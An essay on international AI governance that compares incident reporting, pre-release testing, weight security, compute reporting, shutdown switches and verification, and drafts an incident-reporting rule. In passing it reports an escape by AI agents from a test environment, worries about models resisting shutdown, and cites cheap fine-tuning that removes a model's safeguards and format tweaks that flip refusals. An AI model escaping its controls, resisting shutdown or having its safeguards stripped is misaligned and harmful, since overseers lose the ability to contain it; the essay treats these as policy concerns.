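New York's legislators first set the threshold for harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, but later replaced it with California's definition. Companies that work in both states gain from a single definition, and no state gains much from having its own, so choosing a definition is close to a pure coordination problem.

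An international annex could fix codes for classifying AI incidents by the kind of harm, its cause and its severity, and leave each national law to decide which codes trigger a report. The OECD intends its definitions to work this way, with each jurisdiction setting its own scope. The nearest precedent is the WHO's regulation on naming diseases and causes of death, which makes countries' statistics comparable without requiring any government to treat particular diseases. Sidhu and colleagues similarly distinguish legal definitions, which determine who has to report, from classification schemes, several of which can coexist. The main obstacle is that categories become outdated: a scheme that sorted incidents by technology before today's language models appeared would now put most incidents under "other". The codes should therefore mainly describe harm.

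Report formats are a similar problem. Developers have used the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* since February 2025 to describe how they manage risk, and the first round produced 25 reports. Incident reports vary more. The European Commission asks for a product's database entry and software version, while the OECD asks how people were using the system and how much the system did on its own. The Commission also asks for an "end date" without defining it, so a company could give the day it fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A committee could settle such points quickly.

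Test methods are less stable. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes in format switched leading models between refusing and complying with harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model in good faith and get different results. A standard could first specify what each laboratory must report, such as the exact model version, the wording of the requests, the number of attempts and the tools the model could use. The tests could go into dated editions that specialists revise often, as the ITU does with its recommendations.

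Several governments already set deadlines for incident reports. China did so in rules from 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025).

| Law | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Death | 10 days |
| | Other serious incidents | 15 days |
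| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| China, generative AI services | Illegal content or misuse | "Promptly" |

Most frontier developers therefore already have to report some events to at least one government, but these laws do not require governments to warn each other. The closest precedents for such a duty are the Health Regulations and the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl, and it took effect the next month. It requires a state to tell others at once about an accident whose radiation could reach them. The main obstacle is that those who report first may suffer for it, as South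 Africa did when it reported a new COVID-19 variant. A common deadline is feasible if the list of events is short and the rule protects early reporters.

### Testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only by agreement with developers (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Chemical safety offers a precedent for making such tests part of a binding arrangement. A 1981 OECD council decision requires members to accept each other's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and rules of good practice. National inspectors check the laboratories, and officials from other members check the inspectors. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. Several countries outside the OECD, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined the arrangement.

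AI regulators could likewise recognise each other's test results, with each regulator still deciding whether a model can be released in its own market. This would also help protect secrets, because evaluators in the developer's home country could handle the unreleased model while foreign officials checked only how those evaluators worked.

AI models are harder to test than chemicals, which stay the same after the test. A developer may update a model every few weeks, and users may connect it to new tools. Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. Levy and Perl note that no AI rule puts a number on acceptable risk, whereas in aviation a critical system such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a model fails less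 than once in 10,000 uses would therefore take 30,000 clean tests, and showing that it meets the aviation figure would take three billion.

Levy and Perl propose a shortcut in which a regulator first sets the acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions the system must handle. A statistical tool then makes small random changes to the inputs, records how close each answer comes to a mistake, and uses these results to estimate the failure rate. The tester does not need access to the model's internals. On aviation networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true figure. But the method measures random errors, not deliberate attacks, so it could suit a car's automatic brakes, which Levy and Perl use as their example, far better than a chatbot that a terrorist is trying to trick.

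Independent testing could become binding across borders if several large markets required it, but hardly any outside the EU do. Each certificate would also have to name one model version and expire when the developer changed that version materially, and evaluators would need the power to update the tests without a new treaty.

### Weights and large training runs

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, described five levels of security for weights, from stopping amateurs to resisting the best-equipped states. Auditors can check locks, access logs and staff vetting, but the only convincing test of the top level is to attack the company with a state's full resources. The report on that attack would show thieves how to steal the weights.

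The nearest precedent for a binding standard on the security of AI model weights is a 1980 convention that sets levels of physical protection for nuclear material being transported internationally. In 2005 its parties agreed to extend it to material inside each country, but the amendment took effect only in 2016. A standard for defending weights against hackers would be badly out of date after eleven years. Governments also have mixed motives, because the states best able to write such a standard include those most interested in stealing weights.

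The rule would not cover models whose developers publish the weights, and the best of these are Chinese. Keeping weights secret also does not protect a model's safeguards from every attack. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used the developer's own paid service to undo a model's safeguards with ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. A binding international standard is unlikely now, though national laws could impose a similar requirement and companies already have a commercial reason to guard their weights.

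Computing providers could more easily report very large training runs. They already record customers' chip use for billing, and Ansari describes software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. A 2023 US executive order required providers to report some large runs by foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The nearest precedent is banking, where firms must identify their customers and report suspicious payments under rules that the Financial Action Task Force promotes worldwide.

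Customers can get around such a rule by splitting a run among providers, enlarging a smaller model after training it, or training a model on the outputs of a bigger one. Companies that own their data centres have no provider to report them. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), customers might also move to countries without the rule, and states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained. The paper also suggests that an American provider could report to the government of the customer's country if that country is a close ally.

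Ansari reports that the computation used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during two years of talks, so a fixed threshold would become outdated. Reporting could become binding if specialists adjusted the threshold at least once a year by tacit acceptance, if the duty to report covered companies' own data centres, and if countries that make or export advanced chips supplied them only where that duty applied.

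### Switches and halts

The radio treaty already requires every space station to carry a device that can stop its transmissions at once on command from the ground. An AI rule could similarly require a developer to stop every copy of a model that it runs within a fixed time. Inspectors could test this without warning, and the test would reveal little about how the model works. Computing providers could act as a backup, because they can remove a model from the machines they rent out, as *Deployment Corrections* (2023) points out.

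In the Starlink dispute, Norway refused to order a shutdown without an explicit requirement, so an AI shutdown rule would have to name who can order one and on what grounds. The rule would work only for models that developers host, because nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded. A drill shows that the switch works when the model does nothing to prevent it, but safety researchers worry more about a model that tries to. Within those limits, the rule is feasible if a few large markets make it a condition of sale.

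A switch built into the chips would reach further. In one design that Ansari reviews, thousands of small security blocks across a chip each need a new cryptographic licence from time to time, and a block without one disables the part of the chip it controls. Another scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its speed. No such system is ready for regulators to use, and few governments would accept one, because whoever issued the licences could turn off another country's computers.

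A rule that halts development also needs a trigger, and each candidate has a flaw. Regulators can measure the computation used in training, but it predicts danger poorly. Tests of dangerous capabilities predict it better, but have the problems described above. The ideal trigger would be the risk itself, such as the chance that a release leads to a biological attack. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, judged such estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and otherwise as one of several factors in a company's decision to proceed. Sixteen companies promised in Seoul that year to state the thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable, but each could choose its own.

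*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Four would prohibit training above a set amount of computation, but their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By contrast, the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and its inspectors can weigh plutonium. Halting training above such a limit is also the most demanding commitment in the eight plans, because a state that secretly continued could gain a lead over those that stopped. A binding halt is unlikely now, although the 2025 Athens Roundtable held closed talks on "measurable and enforceable" limits (The Future Society, 2026).

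### Benefit and feasibility

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, rated nine policy areas by four incentives for states to act together: harm that crosses borders, companies' ability to move to laxer countries, unequal capacity to govern, and the need for different countries' systems to work together. They found strong benefits in the oversight of computing providers, content provenance (records of where images and text come from), model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management protocols. They found lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance, chip distribution and bias reduction.

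The ratings by Dennis and colleagues agree fairly well with the table on incidents and evaluations. They are more favourable to the oversight of computing providers because they measure how much states would gain by acting together, while the six questions also ask whether states would keep following the rule. If customers can move training runs to laxer countries, governments have more reason to agree on a common rule, but each also has more reason to be lax itself. The date also matters, because the American order on computing providers was still in force when they published the paper in November 2024.

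Chip distribution shows the opposite disagreement. A government that already controls chip exports gains little by sharing the decision, so a low or mixed rating makes sense as a description of incentives. The Centre for Future Generations' *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a co-publisher's summary of the study, concludes that the lower-rated areas belong at the national level or need less international action. But chips are the most valuable thing governments could withhold from a country that breaks other AI rules. Leaving chip distribution entirely to national policy would leave the strongest penalty with the United States and a few allies, who would use it for their own purposes.

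### A draft rule on incidents

A common reporting deadline needs a text that companies and officials can apply without a lawyer's help. A short version could read as follows.

1. Trigger: A developer must report each of these events, whether or not it has caused harm: someone steals or leaks weights that the developer keeps private; a model gets past the controls around it, including the limits of a test environment; or a model gives a user substantial help towards a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. The developer must report any other event, or group of events with the same cause within 30 days, if at least two answers are yes. Has it seriously harmed people, property or essential services? Was it unexpected? Does it affect people in more than one country? Could other developers' models fail in the same way?
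2. Deadline: The clock starts when the developer first has credible evidence from any source. It must report a listed event within 24 hours and any other event within 72. A fuller account follows within 15 days, and the cause, so far as the developer knows it, within 90.
3. Recipient: The developer reports to its national authority, which must warn the authorities of affected states within 24 hours. If its home state has not joined the agreement, the developer reports to a member state where it offers the model.
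4. Confidentiality: Reports leave out weights, users' personal data and working methods of attack. Authorities may use them only to contain the event, find its cause and warn others. They publish a summary after 90 days.
5. Protection: A report made on time is not an admission of fault, and no authority may base a fine on it alone. Other states may restrict the product only as far as containment requires, with published reasons and a review after 30 days. A developer that reports late or hides an event loses this protection.

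The listed events resemble smallpox and the other diseases that a state must report to the WHO after a single case, and the four questions are adapted from the WHO's outbreak chart. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers should have to report some events without proof of harm. A developer may see a model help with a weapon, or learn that someone has stolen the model's weights, but any harm happens later, where the developer can't see it. Under European and Californian law, the duty to report would mostly begin only after harm occurs. Starting the deadline at the first evidence avoids a weakness in the Health Regulations, whose deadline begins only after the ministry has made its assessment. The clause on fault follows European practice. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal,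 the European Commission does not treat a report as an admission of fault.

Developers would accept only part of this. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for precise triggers and for deadlines that companies can meet before finishing their analysis. The draft provides both. But the Forum wants near misses to stay in voluntary channels, because broad duties could bury the important reports and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The draft keeps reporting voluntary for most near misses but makes it mandatory for the three listed events, because any of them could come before a catastrophe.

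Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's model on the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Gomez and colleagues report that Grok produced about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. The case was one of ten incidents on which they tested their own criteria for international escalation.

None of the three listed events had happened, so the draft's four questions would decide the case. A single image might not count as serious harm, but the draft groups thousands of images that have one cause. The harm was serious and crossed borders, so two of the answers would be yes and xAI would have had to report it. Gomez and colleagues needed a similar grouping rule to catch the case. Even then, when they applied the numerical scale strictly, the images reached only level 3 of 5 in any one category, because the scale has no good measure for distress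 or loss of dignity. The draft doesn't need such a score because it asks for two yes answers instead.

The 72-hour reporting deadline is worse, because at its peak rate Grok would have produced about 480,000 images in that time. The draft should therefore require developers to report any continuing harm within 24 hours and to say what they have done to stop it. Grok would still have produced about 160,000 images in 24 hours, so a reporting rule cannot replace a duty to contain the harm.

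The case also shows how the recipient clause would work. California's law has no provision for adding up many small harms, so xAI might have had nothing to report at home. Under the draft, it would have reported to a member state abroad unless the United States had joined the agreement. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and the draft would still have allowed this, provided they published their reasons and the block was reviewed.

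The images appeared on a public network, so the case shows little about whether the protections would lead a company to disclose something hidden. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 would be a better test, and it falls under the draft's list, which includes escapes from test environments.

Some harms have no specific starting point from which to count a reporting deadline. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest that companies monitor this rate and alert regulators when it rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This would require companies to report statistics regularly, using agreed categories of harm, rather than file emergency notices.

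### When the most important requirements fit worst

Secure weights and an enforceable halt would probably do most to prevent a catastrophe, but both look unlikely to become binding standards, while common terms and report formats could become binding easily. This fits the argument by Downs and colleagues that shallow commitments are the easiest to keep. Shallow agreements could even do harm if governments presented them as proof that they had dealt with the danger.

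The list in the draft rule is a partial answer because it requires companies to report events that could precede a catastrophe, but reporting a theft of model weights does not recover them.

Better verification could make hard-to-check rules testable. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the things inspectors can already check, or soon will be able to, include how much computing power a developer uses, where it is, and whether the developer follows its stated safety procedures. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the remaining work into three tasks for inspectors: making sure that known data centres obey the rules, tracking every new chip, and finding hidden chips.

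The first two look technically manageable. Inspectors could use cameras, repeat a sample of the declared work, and as a last resort cut the power. New chips are fairly easy to track because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need.

Finding hidden chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws at least 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because its cooling equipment looks unusual for a building of that size. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every site above that level and missed all four below it. A hundred chips, far below that level, fit in a shipping container. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips, perhaps a million have no traceable owner.

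Whether this is good enough depends on the limit that governments choose. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, hidden sites of different sizes would exceed each proposed limit in the following times.

| Limit (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
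| 10²⁵ | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years | 290 days |

A site just small enough to avoid detection by satellite would need about eight years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, so inspectors would have time to find it by other means. It would exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in three days. High limits are therefore much easier to verify than low ones, but as training becomes more efficient, the limit has to fall towards the range where inspections fail. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might hide 10,000 chips or more if it deliberately concealed a site. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other.

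New hardware could help verify what declared sites are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, to give a treaty partner evidence of what the chips did. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of an Nvidia chip's electric current to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. Neither approach finds undeclared sites.

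Meters and off-switches inside the chips are further away. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most are among the least mature. He cites estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the new chips to spread widely. If the work had started in April 2026, when he published, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034, and by then more countries may be able to make advanced chips. He argues that governments should not wait for tamper-proof hardware, since the IAEA's inspections rely on making tampering visible.

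Where nobody can yet measure safety, governments could bind developers to a process. Before a large training run, a developer would have to state in writing which capabilities would make it stop. It would test for them at fixed intervals, have an outside reviewer confirm the tests, record who decided to continue, and report within a deadline if the model developed any of them. An inspector could check each step without knowing how dangerous the model was. Dennis and colleagues rated risk management protocols highly, which supports a common rule of this kind.

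Aviation's software rules give some reason to think that the documents governing an AI model are easier to certify than its behaviour. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that these rules trace each requirement to a test, which works when the same input always produces the same output. AI models do not behave that way, but the instructions and policies that govern them are fixed texts, so a reviewer can check whether they define success, name the evidence they need and set a date or event after which they expire. Zietsman is promoting his own scoring system for such documents, so an independent group should test it before anyone puts it in a rule.

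The best precedent for a binding rule about process is the Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994. It requires its parties to have an independent regulator, assess each plant's safety and submit regular reports for other governments to question, but it sets no numerical limits on reactor risk. Taking part does not guarantee safety, since Japan had done so for years before the Fukushima accident in 2011. An AI company could likewise follow every required step but set its thresholds so high that no model would ever cross them. Publishing the thresholds would let regulators and rivals compare them, and a regulator could later make the strictest workable ones a minimum.

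Exact thresholds are worth drafting even if no government will accept them yet. Codex had precise limits for decades before the WTO agreements gave them force, and governments adopted the nuclear notification convention quickly after a disaster. If an AI disaster created similar urgency, diplomats would have only months to write a rule, and a tested draft would help them much more than a declaration of principles.
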